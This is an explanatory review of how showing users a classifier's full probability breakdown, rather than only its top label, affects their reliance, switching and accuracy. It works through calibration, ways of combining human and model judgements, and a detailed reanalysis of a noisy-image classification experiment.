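# How showing a model's probability breakdown instead of a single prediction changes users' judgements

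## What the model computes, what the user sees and how the effect is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as a species for a photograph, a diagnosis for a patient's record, or A, B, C or D for an exam question. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label, and the interface designer decides how much of this the user sees. A single-label display shows only the most likely label (the top label), without any numbers. A probability breakdown shows the probabilities of all the possible labels, or of several of them. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed experiments on decisions that people make with a model's help, and found that most of the systems showed only the top prediction, while a few also showed alternatives.

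Researchers have run experiments to test whether the choice of display changes how often people agree with the model, how confident they feel, whether they catch its mistakes, and how often they are right. The results are hard to interpret without knowing where the percentages come from, what they can mean, and how researchers score people's responses to them.

### From scores to a label

A typical neural-network classifier ends with one raw score per label. The scores can take any value, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

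probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a three-label classifier gives a photograph the scores 2.0 for wolf, 1.5 for husky and 0.5 for fox. Their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 13.52. Dividing each by 13.52 gives 55% for wolf, 33% for husky and 12% for fox. Taking exponentials makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. The percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would not change them.

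A separate step reduces the three numbers to one label, nearly always the one with the largest number. For the first photograph, that label is "wolf". A second photograph, with scores of 3.0, 0.5 and −0.5, gets probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, so its label is also "wolf". A single-label display shows users the same word for both photographs and leaves out the lead, which is the top label's probability minus that of the label it is compared with. The wolf's lead over the husky is 22 percentage points in the first photograph and 83 in the second.

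Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate text, so researchers have to extract probabilities for the answer options. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, did this in several ways on multiple-choice questions. They took the probability the model gave to each of the tokens (units of text) A, B, C and D as its next output, and rescaled the four to sum to one. They also asked the model the same question ten times and counted how often it gave each letter, which yields probabilities in steps of ten percentage points. In a third method, they asked the model to state a confidence percentage along with its answer. Because that percentage covers only the answer given, researchers who want a breakdown have to ask for several guesses with a probability for each. According to earlier work cited in *Hearsay or Fact?*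 (2026), asking for several guesses also reduces calibration error.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Exactly 0.8 seldom comes up twice, so in practice researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, bin by bin, the average stated probability with the share that turned out right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

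ECE = sum over bins of (cases in the bin ÷ all cases) × |share right − mean stated probability|

A small example with 200 predictions:

| Mean stated probability | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 78 | 78% | 12 points | 0.50 × 12 = 6 |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 points | 0.30 × 0 = 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points | 0.20 × 10 = 2 |

The ECE is 8 percentage points, or 0.08. The model is overconfident at the top of its range and underconfident at the bottom. The formula takes absolute values, so these two errors add up instead of cancelling.

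Guo and colleagues found that deep networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but badly overconfident. Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by the same constant before the softmax step. Dividing the first photograph's scores by 2 changes 55%, 33% and 12% to 44%, 35% and 21%. The label is still "wolf". This kind of recalibration changes every number in a breakdown, but users who are shown only the label see no difference.

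ECE, as researchers usually compute it, checks only the top label's probability, which is an important limitation when users see the full breakdown. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) imagine two classifiers that both report "no creature" at 90%, but one puts the remaining 10% on a person and the other on an animal. A check of the top label treats the classifiers as equal, though a self-driving car should perhaps treat them differently. The researchers also construct a three-label model that always gives its top label 60% and is right 60% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero. Yet when it gives the three labels 60%, 10% and 30%, the true frequencies are 70%, 0% and 30%. Even perfect calibration doesn't make a breakdown useful, because a model could achieve it by giving every input the same percentages, equal to each label's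 overall frequency, which would give users no information about the particular case.

A language model's calibration depends on how one extracts its probabilities. Across 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports the same order for exam questions in African languages, with an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence against 0.429 for token probabilities, but practically no difference in English. The order is not stable, though. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's short written answers fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probability. The mean probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Token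 probabilities may also be less reliable for recent reasoning models, according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). An experimenter who shows users a language model's percentages could therefore have shown them quite different ones by extracting the probabilities another way.

### Two readings of the same percentages

Even a well-calibrated 60% can mean two things. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) distinguish between model confidence and human label variation. Suppose a model gives an online comment 60% for "offensive" and 40% for "harmless". If the 60% is model confidence, the model's label is correct for 60% of all the comments it labels with that probability. If it is human label variation, 60 out of 100 people would call this particular comment offensive.

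The difference should affect what a user does next. If the 60% is model confidence, there is a right answer that the model may have missed, and the user might find it by looking harder. If it reflects label variation, looking harder won't settle the question because people disagree about the answer. The ambiguity is clearest in Baan and colleagues' example of a model that gives every label the same probability, which could mean either that all the answers are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction.

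Training does not settle whether the probabilities express the model's confidence or variation between people. Most language classifiers learn from a single human label per example. The training method gives them no way to represent how likely they are to be wrong, and they can learn variation between people only as far as the data contain it. Baan and colleagues propose using the probabilities to represent human variation and building a separate component to predict errors. Experiments that score participants as right or wrong assume that each case has one correct label, which fits the model-confidence reading. Participants may still take "wolf 55%" to mean that opinions differ.

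### What changes when a breakdown replaces a label

Showing "wolf 55%, husky 33%, fox 12%" instead of "wolf" changes several things at once. The top label now has a probability. The user also sees two named alternatives and may not have thought of either. The three labels are ranked, and the user can see the gaps between their probabilities. The user also has six items to read instead of one.

Any of these could affect people without the others. The 55% might put someone off a correct answer even if huskies never came up. The word "husky" might prompt a second look at the animal's ears without any number beside it. The extra reading might lead a person in a hurry to ignore the lot. If users of the breakdown do better or worse than users of the single label, the result alone does not reveal which piece was responsible. Displays that carry only some of the pieces help to separate them:

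| Display | Number on the top label | Alternatives named | Ranking | Size of the lead | Items to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| Wolf 55% | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| Fox, husky, wolf (alphabetical) | no | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Wolf, husky, fox (likeliest first) | no | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Wolf 55%, husky 33%, fox 12% | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |

Prediction sets, which are lists whose length varies with the model's uncertainty, alter the number of labels as well.

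Few studies compare the top and bottom rows while holding everything else constant. Lai and colleagues' survey lists twelve papers that showed people a classifier's confidence and six that showed alternative predictions, with only four papers on both lists. Two studies of "showing uncertainty" may therefore have tested different things. Sometimes the model changes along with the display. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave people visual puzzles. The group that saw a probability for every answer saw the output of a network called DCNet, while the group that saw only a predicted answer got an even mix of predictions from DCNet and a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers picked puzzles so that the model was right 60% of the time in every condition, but two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes,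 some easier to spot than others.

### Answering twice or answering once

In a before-and-after design, also called the judge-advisor system, the participant answers alone, sees the model's output, and then answers again. In a typical trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, received the AI's advice, and then gave a final prediction and a new rating. In a single-answer design, the participant sees the output from the start and answers once, and researchers compare groups that saw different displays. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used some version of the before-and-after design and 4 used the single-answer design, with some using both.

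The first answer is valuable because a participant can agree with the model without relying on it. If the model outputs "wolf" and the participant answers "wolf", they may have followed the model or may have thought so all along. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer already matches the advice. With the first answer, researchers can also calculate a benchmark proposed in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which is how well someone could have done by combining their own judgement with the model's output in the best possible way.

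Asking users for a first answer has the drawback of changing the behaviour under study. Lai and colleagues describe it as a way to make people think more deliberately about their own decision. A before-and-after experiment may therefore understate how readily people accept a label that is on the screen from the beginning, as it is in most software.

### Scoring the response

Five measures recur in these experiments:

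- Agreement is the share of cases in which the user's final answer is the model's top label.
- Switching is changing one's first answer after seeing the model's output, whether or not to the model's label.
- Over-reliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong.
- Under-reliance is rejecting the model's answer when it is right.
- Error recovery is the share of the model's wrong answers for which the user gives the correct answer.

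All five describe behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because people also rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time. With three or more labels, a user can avoid over-reliance without error recovery, for example by rejecting a wrong "wolf" but choosing "fox" when the animal is a husky.

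Studies measure over-reliance in different ways, and the results can differ widely. Suppose the model is wrong in 100 cases. The user's first answer was correct in 40 of them, matched the model's wrong label in 30, and was a different wrong label in the other 30. After seeing the output, the user switches to the model's label in 10 of the cases with a correct first answer and 10 of those with a different wrong label, and changes nothing else. Over-reliance in the broad sense is now 50%, because the final answer matches the model's in 50 cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the first answer differed from the model's, which gives 20 out of 70, or 29%. The definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* covers only correct first answers that the user gave up, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. The switch rate in *Adjust for Trust* also counts only moves to the model's prediction,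 so it misses users whom a breakdown leads to switch to the model's second most probable label.

Agreement and error recovery together determine how often the user is right. There are only two ways to reach a correct answer: the model is right and the user goes along with it, or the model is wrong and the user finds the answer anyway. Hence

user accuracy = model accuracy × agreement when the model is right + model error rate × error recovery

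Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the model was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones and recovered from 27.5% of the errors, which gives 0.60 × 62.5 + 0.40 × 27.5 = 48.5% correct. People who also saw a probability for each option agreed with 55.0% and recovered from 35.0%, which gives 47.0%. Their error recovery was 7.5 points higher and their agreement 7.5 points lower, but their accuracy was slightly lower because the model was right more often than wrong. With 20 people in each group, a difference of 1.5 points is no evidence that either display is better. To offset each point of lost agreement with correct answers, error recovery must rise by 1.5 points when a model is right 60% of the time and by nine points when it is right 90% of the time.

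## What a full breakdown can tell a user that one label cannot

Someone looking at a photograph or a patient's record usually has some idea of the answer before seeing the model's output. A breakdown's usefulness depends on what it adds to that idea. To estimate how much it could add, we can compare how often an ideal user, who combines their own idea with the model's output without error, would be right when shown the full breakdown and when shown a single label.

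### The combination formula

The ideal user multiplies their own probability for each label by the model's, then divides each product by the total so that the results sum to one:

combined probability of a label = (user's probability × model's probability) ÷ sum of (user's probability × model's probability) over all labels

Multiplying the user's probabilities by the model's and rescaling follows from Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, under two assumptions. The first is that every label is equally likely before anyone looks at the case. The second is that the user's errors are independent of the model's, so that once the true label is known, the user's opinion doesn't help predict the model's output. If some labels are more common than others, both sets of probabilities already reflect that, and multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing each product by the label's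 overall frequency before rescaling corrects this. There is no similarly simple correction for dependent errors. The formula also doesn't correct for inaccurate probabilities from either the user or the model.

Suppose a user thinks A is unlikely and cannot choose between B and C. The table shows what happens when this user sees the full breakdown from two different model outputs, and when the display shows only "A, 50%" and the user splits the remaining 50% evenly.

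| | A | B | C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own belief | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | B or C |
| Model output 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Combined with output 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 | B |
| Model output 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
| Combined with output 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | C |
| "A, 50%", rest split evenly | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Combined with "A, 50%" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | three-way tie |

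For output 1, the products are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.30, and 0.16 ÷ 0.30 is 0.53. Both outputs have A as the top label with the same probability, but the best answer is B for one and C for the other.

If the two outputs are equally common, a user who sees the full breakdown will be right 53% of the time. A user who sees only "A, 50%" will be right 33% of the time, whichever label they pick. The bare label "A" can be even worse, because it also hides the model's uncertainty. A user who knows only that the model is right in 70% of all cases might put 70% on A and 15% on each of the others. The formula then gives A a 54% chance, but A's real chance in these two cases is 33%.

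Under the formula, the combined odds between two labels are the user's odds multiplied by the model's odds. The user thought B and C equally likely, and output 1 gives B four times the probability of C, so the combined odds are four to one in favour of B. The ideal user therefore needs the ratio between the two probabilities, and the lead in percentage points is only a rough guide to it. A ten-point lead is a ratio of 1.25 to one when the probabilities are 50% and 40%, but six to one when they are 12% and 2%.

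### When the extra numbers matter

With two labels, one percentage gives the full breakdown, since 70% for "yes" means 30% for "no". With three labels, a user who knows the top label's percentage needs one more number to work out the rest, and with sixteen labels, fourteen more. An experiment that shows a confidence percentage on a yes-or-no question therefore shows people the full breakdown, so it cannot test how adding the runner-up labels' percentages affects their judgements.

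With more labels, the gain depends on what the user already knows. The next table uses the same two equally common model outputs as the example and varies only the probability the user initially gives to A. The user always splits the rest evenly between B and C.

| User's belief in A | Right with "A, 50%" | Right with full breakdown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 89% | 89% | 0 points |
| 0.20 | 33% | 53% | 20 points |
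| 0 | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

A full breakdown helps most when a user can rule out the model's top label but not the runner-up. Suppose the model ranks three labels, A, B and C, from most to least likely. A user who knows the answer is not A but cannot tell B from C can see from the breakdown that the model gives B a higher probability. A user who can rule out both A and B already knows the answer is C, and one who already favours A will answer A under either display.

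The full breakdown also helps less when the model is confident, because the other probabilities will then seldom change the best answer. If the model gives label A 90%, the other labels share 10%, so one of them can be the best answer only if the user's own evidence favours it over A by more than nine to one.

A user with no opinion of their own should take the top label if all mistakes are equally bad, but often some are worse than others. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who assesses skin photographs remotely and might send a patient straight to a specialist because the model gives a moderate probability to a rare but deadly condition. If missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the doctor should refer whenever the probability of melanoma is above about 9%. The doctor should therefore not refer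 a patient when the model gives psoriasis 60%, eczema 35% and melanoma 5%, but should when it gives psoriasis 60%, melanoma 35% and eczema 5%. A display of only the top label and its probability would show "psoriasis, 60%" in both cases. Hullman and colleagues argue that, for a user with no other information, the correct probabilities of all the possible states are the most informative signal a display could give.

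### Shared mistakes and wrong numbers

The gain shrinks when user and model make the same errors. Suppose their estimates both draw on the same blurred ear, and each gives 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C. The formula combines these into 91%, 7% and 2%. If they used no other evidence, the probability of A should stay at 70%, and the formula has made the user overconfident.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that when a model already gives the true probabilities for the features it uses, multiplying in an informative human answer based on the same features moves the result away from the truth. They also tested this way of combining answers on photographs of skin lesions, with other classifiers standing in for the human. One stand-in used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Combining its answers with an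 image classifier's probabilities worked best when those probabilities were well calibrated. When the stand-in was a copy of the image classifier, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version of that classifier. Better probabilities are therefore sure to improve the combined result only if the human has information the model lacks.

Wrong probabilities in the breakdown can make the user's choice worse. If the screen shows output 1 when output 2 is correct, the user in the first table picks B and has a 13% chance of being right, compared with 33% if they hadn't seen the runner-ups. A calibration check on the top label alone would miss this error, because the top label's 50% is correct in both outputs. In this example, the breakdown helps on balance as long as it ranks B and C correctly more than half the time.

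### Combining people's answers with a model's probabilities

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, used a computer to apply the formula to real human answers. They had only one label from a person for each image, with no probabilities, so they filled in the human side with a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each answer for each true label. If someone answered "dog", the multiplier for "bear" was the share of bears that people call dogs. In one example, a person mistook a bear for a dog, the network gave "bear" 78% after calibration, and the combination still gave "bear" 74%.

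Their comparison comes close to setting a single label against a breakdown. They combined the person's label either with the network's label or with its probabilities for all sixteen categories. For images with added noise and a network called VGG-19, the shares of wrong answers were:

| | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0% | 39.8% |
| Network alone | 11.1% | 22.1% |
| Person's label and network's label | 6.8% | 21.9% |
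| Person's label and uncalibrated probabilities | 7.5% | 19.5% |
| Person's label and calibrated probabilities | 6.0% | 19.6% |

Calibrated probabilities did better than the bare label at both noise levels. Uncalibrated ones did worse than the label on the clearest images and better on the noisiest. Kerrigan and colleagues also varied how extreme the probabilities were without changing the network's labels. When the probabilities were nearly equal across labels, the network had little influence, so combining its output with a person's judgement produced about as many errors as the person made alone. When they were close to 0% and 100%, the combination made about as many errors as the network alone. The comparison with the bare label does not separate the effect of the top label's probability from that of the other probabilities, so some of the benefit may come from the top one.

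*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) dropped the assumption of independent errors and estimated how strongly the errors were correlated. In the study, 145 people gave 28,997 answers, sorting noisy images into sixteen categories and rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers from the 2010s labelled the same images. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Combining a person's judgement with a classifier's therefore has more to add than combining those of two people or two classifiers.

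The classifier's probabilities were also more useful than the other information the researchers tried. Adding them to a combination that already used people's confidence ratings and typical confusions raised accuracy from 91.1% to 93.3% with the least noise, and from 70.1% to 74.8% with the most. The probabilities had about two and a half times the effect of the confidence ratings. That seems a fair comparison of what was available, but not of the two sources in general, because the classifier supplied sixteen numbers per image and the person one rating out of three.

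Steyvers and colleagues found that a person paired with a classifier outperformed both two people and two classifiers only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate on their own. If their errors were uncorrelated, the gap in accuracy could be larger, but there would still be a limit. The classifiers in this study are long out of date, and when a model is far more accurate than its user, even the best way of combining their judgements may gain little from the user's opinion.

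### What the display offers and what people use

None of these participants saw the model's output, so the results show what information the two sources contain together, and a person who does see the output may get less out of it. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that a person with a model can do no better than the better of the two alone, either because there was nothing to gain from combining them or because the person relied on the model in the wrong cases. They suggest comparing people's final answers with a statistical combination of the answers that the same person and model gave separately.

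*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general tool, developed for research on charts. It calculates two scores for an imaginary rational agent facing the same task as the participants. The rational baseline is the agent's score without the display, and the rational benchmark is its score with the display. The difference is the value of the information. In the paper's example, the agent decides whether to salt a car park before a night that may freeze. It loses 100 points if it doesn't salt and the night freezes, and 10 if it salts and the night doesn't freeze. The expected temperature is always 5 °C, but the spread around it varies, so the chance of frost is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often. Without a forecast, the agent does best by never salting, and loses 8.0 points a night on average. If it sees the spread, it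 salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.7 on average, so the spread is worth 2.3 points a night. A chart of the expected temperature alone would add nothing, however well people read it, because it would be the same every night.

The same reasoning applies to labels. In the first worked example, the agent scores 33% with "A, 50%" and 53% with the full breakdown, so the shorter display lowers the achievable score by 20 percentage points, however well people use it. If real users of the full breakdown were right 43% of the time, they would get about half of that 20-point benefit and lose the rest through how they used the breakdown.

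*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides that second kind of loss again. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. To separate them, the researchers calculate how well a rational agent would do if it had to follow the model as often as the participants did. They reanalysed an experiment on law school admission questions, in which Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the model. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the model on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that the rational agent gained almost nothing from their opinions,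 so no display could have made the pair much better than the model alone.

A drawback of this benchmark for studying breakdowns is that it allows the agent only two choices, the person's first answer or the model's top label. Suppose the user from the first table, who hesitates between B and C, starts with C. After seeing output 1, they should switch to B, which is neither their first answer nor the model's top label. An experiment using this benchmark would leave out the cases in which runners-up matter most.

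Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, avoid the restriction by asking how well a rational agent could do if it saw only people's decisions, only the model's predictions, or both. They applied this to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or faked. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the information available from all sources, compared with about 15% for people's unaided judgements and about 30% for the judgements they made with the model's help. The task had only two labels, so runners-up played no part, but people's assisted judgements still contained less than half as much information as the model's predictions.

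An experiment from the same work, in which 421 people guessed house prices, is also relevant to shared mistakes. It compared two models of about equal accuracy, one of which used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. That model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the other by 6.0, a small difference in the direction the theory predicts.

### The objection that people do not reason this way

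Hardly anyone multiplies probabilities in their head, and evidence suggests that even experts depart from the formula. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists who received a model's probabilities. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave the model too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own. Ignoring the overlap amounts to using the formula where its independence assumption fails. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) adds that the radiologists had been told the probabilities were well calibrated, yet many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. It suggests that working with probabilities takes effort, so people under time pressure fall back on rough rules or ignore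 the numbers.

The benchmark sets an upper limit on how well people could do with a given display, and Wu and colleagues say it is useful even if real people don't behave like rational agents. If people score well below the limit, the gap shows how much is lost, and if the limit itself is low, training users better will not raise it. This justifies the benchmark as a measure, but it is less help to a designer, because a breakdown with a high limit may still do worse in practice than a single label that people use well. Only experiments can show which works better, and whether people shown a breakdown ever switch to the model's second choice.

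The benchmark is also fair only if participants had enough information to reach it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Of the 39 that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best answer. To use "A 50%, B 40%, C 10%" as the formula requires, people need to know how common each label is, how far they can trust the percentages, and how the experimenter will score their answers. Without that information, a participant who picks A over B may be reasoning well from different assumptions.

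## Switching answers: one label against sixteen shaded labels

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, came close to directly testing a breakdown against a single label. They recruited 135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and asked each to sort 192 photographs into sixteen categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. The researchers had distorted most of the photographs with visual noise at seven strengths.

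For each photograph, participants chose a category and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then saw a classifier's advice and chose again. Finally, the screen showed the correct answer, so participants could learn how much to trust the classifier. For 69 people, the advice was the top label alone, highlighted in green. The other 66 saw all sixteen labels, each shaded between white and dark green according to its probability, with a colour bar to explain the scale.

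Each person worked with one of three classifiers throughout. All three were versions of the image network VGG-19 and differed in how much extra training they had on noisy photographs:

| Classifier | Extra training | Accuracy | People who saw one label | People who saw sixteen shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | well below people's | 24 | 23 |
| B | a tenth of one pass through the images | about equal to people's | 24 | 23 |
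| C | ten passes | above people's | 21 | 20 |

For each classifier, only the display differed between the groups. But the shaded display introduced every part of a probability breakdown at once, except the exact numbers. Each shade covered a range of probabilities, so two labels with somewhat different probabilities could look the same.

### More switching with the weaker classifiers, less with the best

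The researchers report their results as changes in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If people are right 60% of the time, their odds of being right are 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. Lowering those odds by 23% gives 1.155, which is a probability of 1.155 ÷ 2.155, or 54%, about six percentage points lower.

The next table shows how the odds changed when people saw sixteen shaded labels instead of one label. To give a sense of scale, it also converts the changes into percentages for an imaginary group that, with the single label, is right 60% of the time and switches answers 20% of the time.

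| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer | 60% correct becomes | Odds of switching | 20% switching becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% lower | 54% | 56% higher | 28% |
| B | no significant change | – | 41% higher | 26% |
| C | 14% higher | 63% | 30% lower | 15% |

With every classifier and both displays, people were right more often on average after the advice than before it. Classifier A's sixteen shaded labels still helped people, but less than its single label did.

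People switched answers more often on noisier photographs and less often when they had rated themselves confident in their first answer. Compared with a single label, the shaded labels reduced switching with classifier C when people were confident, but increased it with classifier A whether or not they were confident.

### Where the switches went

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues treat switching as a measure of reliance on the classifier, but they counted every change of answer, including changes to labels the classifier didn't rank first.

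This matters more for the shaded display, which can suggest several new answers at once. Some of the extra switching with classifiers A and B may come from people taking the classifier's second choice, which is how a breakdown could help them most. Some may also come from people wavering between pale shades. The published figures don't distinguish between the two.

Accuracy partly shows whether switching helped. A switch raises accuracy if it replaces a wrong answer with the right one, lowers it if it does the reverse, and has no effect if both answers are wrong. With classifier B, people switched more but were right about as often, so the extra switches must have either helped and hurt about equally or replaced one wrong label with another. With classifier A, the shades led to more switching and fewer correct answers, so they probably prompted some switches from right answers to wrong ones.

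Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner measure in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a study of explanations. Participants predicted whether students would drop out of university, and the researchers analysed switching only where the AI's suggestion contradicted the participant's first choice. Because there were only two possible answers, every such switch adopted the AI's answer. Researchers using sixteen labels would also have to report which label people switched to.

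### Nine thousand answers from 47 people

The comparison for classifier A rests on about 9,000 answers, but they came from only 47 people. Someone who is good at identifying noisy photographs will be right on many of them, and someone stubborn will rarely switch answers. If one group happened to have a few more such people, that would affect hundreds of answers.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues describe regressions that adjust for the noise level but mention no adjustment for the individual participant. Their confidence intervals are about as narrow as 9,000 independent answers would give. By contrast, Spillner and colleagues allowed for differences between participants and between tasks, because each person had answered several questions. The 2023 analysis of final accuracy, as described, also did not use people's first answers, which could have corrected for differences in skill between the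 groups.

A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Intervals that ignore repeated answers should be wider by a factor of

√(1 + (answers per person − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. With 192 answers each and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is 2.2. Intervals that much wider would leave both accuracy effects indistinguishable from zero. The increases in switching with classifiers A and B would still be clear, and the decrease with classifier C would only just remain. The 0.02 is a guess, and people may well differ more than that in how readily they switch. At 0.05 the factor is 3.2, and the increase with classifier A would still stand. That increase is the most secure of the results, and the 14% gain in the odds of a correct answer with classifier C is the least.

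The two published decreases are also probably a little too large. Their intervals fit the sample size only if the researchers calculated how much higher the odds were with the single label, then reported that percentage as the decrease with sixteen shaded labels. Odds that are 23% higher with the single label are 19% lower with the sixteen, because 1 ÷ 1.23 = 0.81. The same correction reduces the 30% fall in switching to 23%.

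### A model of when people take advice

The same group had already built a model of how people use this kind of advice. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, wanted to estimate reliance in single-answer experiments, which record no unaided answer. Their reliance model has four steps:

1. It starts with the probability, θ, that the person would be right without help. This depends on the person's skill (a), the photograph's difficulty (d) and how sharply the photograph separates skilled people from unskilled ones (s), through the equation log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = s × a − d. The researchers estimate these quantities from photographs that people sorted without advice.
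2. The person feels low, medium or high confidence. Confidence tends to rise with θ, but with random variation, and each person has their own thresholds.
3. If the person's own answer matches the classifier's top label, they keep it.
4. If it doesn't, they switch to the top label with a probability that depends on their own confidence (three levels), the classifier's probability for its top label (four levels) and which of three classifiers they are working with. That makes 36 combinations, each with its own estimate.

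An example shows why both kinds of confidence matter. Suppose a person is right half the time alone, the classifier is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person switches to the classifier's answer in 60% of disagreements, regardless of whether it is correct, they are right 80% of the time when the classifier is right (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60) and 20% of the time when it is wrong (0.50 × 0.40). Overall they are right 56% of the time, so they would do better to copy the classifier. If paying attention to confidence lets them switch in 80% of disagreements where the classifier is right and only 30% where it is wrong, they are right 68% of the time.

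Tejeda and colleagues tested the model with 60 people in a single-answer design and 75 in a before-and-after design. Everyone saw the sixteen shades. The researchers inferred that people in the first group took advice more often when they were unsure, when the classifier was confident and when it was more accurate overall, and they observed a similar pattern in the second group. Final accuracy with the three classifiers was 57%, 62% and 68% in the single-answer design, and 56%, 61% and 65% in the before-and-after design. On this task, there was no sign that asking for a first answer changed how well people did.

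People also used the advice well. The average participant's way of taking advice beat 97%, 87% and 92% of randomly generated alternatives for the three classifiers. The researchers attributed this to the task, since most people are expert at recognising everyday objects, and to the feedback after each photograph.

However, the reliance model leaves out the runners-up. If someone privately thinks "dog", notices that "cat" has the second-darkest shade and answers "cat", the model treats "cat" as the answer they originally had in mind. The high scores therefore show that people made good use of the top label and its shade, but not whether they gained anything from the other fifteen labels.

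In an earlier study by the same group, *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people sorted photographs with the sixteen shaded labels switched on for some blocks and off for others. The labels improved accuracy with all three classifiers, including one that was less accurate than people. The researchers concluded that participants showed no automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The results for the weakest classifier support this well, because participants did better than they would have by always copying it. With the other two, participants were about as accurate as the classifier, which could also happen if they copied it nearly every time. No group saw a single label, so the study cannot show how much of the gain depended on showing a breakdown.

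### Was calibration to blame?

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the shades from classifier A misled people because A was the worst calibrated of the three classifiers. This is plausible because A had no extra training, so the noisy photographs were unlike those it had learned from, and a network can be confident and wrong on such inputs. But the researchers give no calibration figures, and A was also the least accurate. They acknowledge that their results cannot separate the effects of accuracy and calibration.

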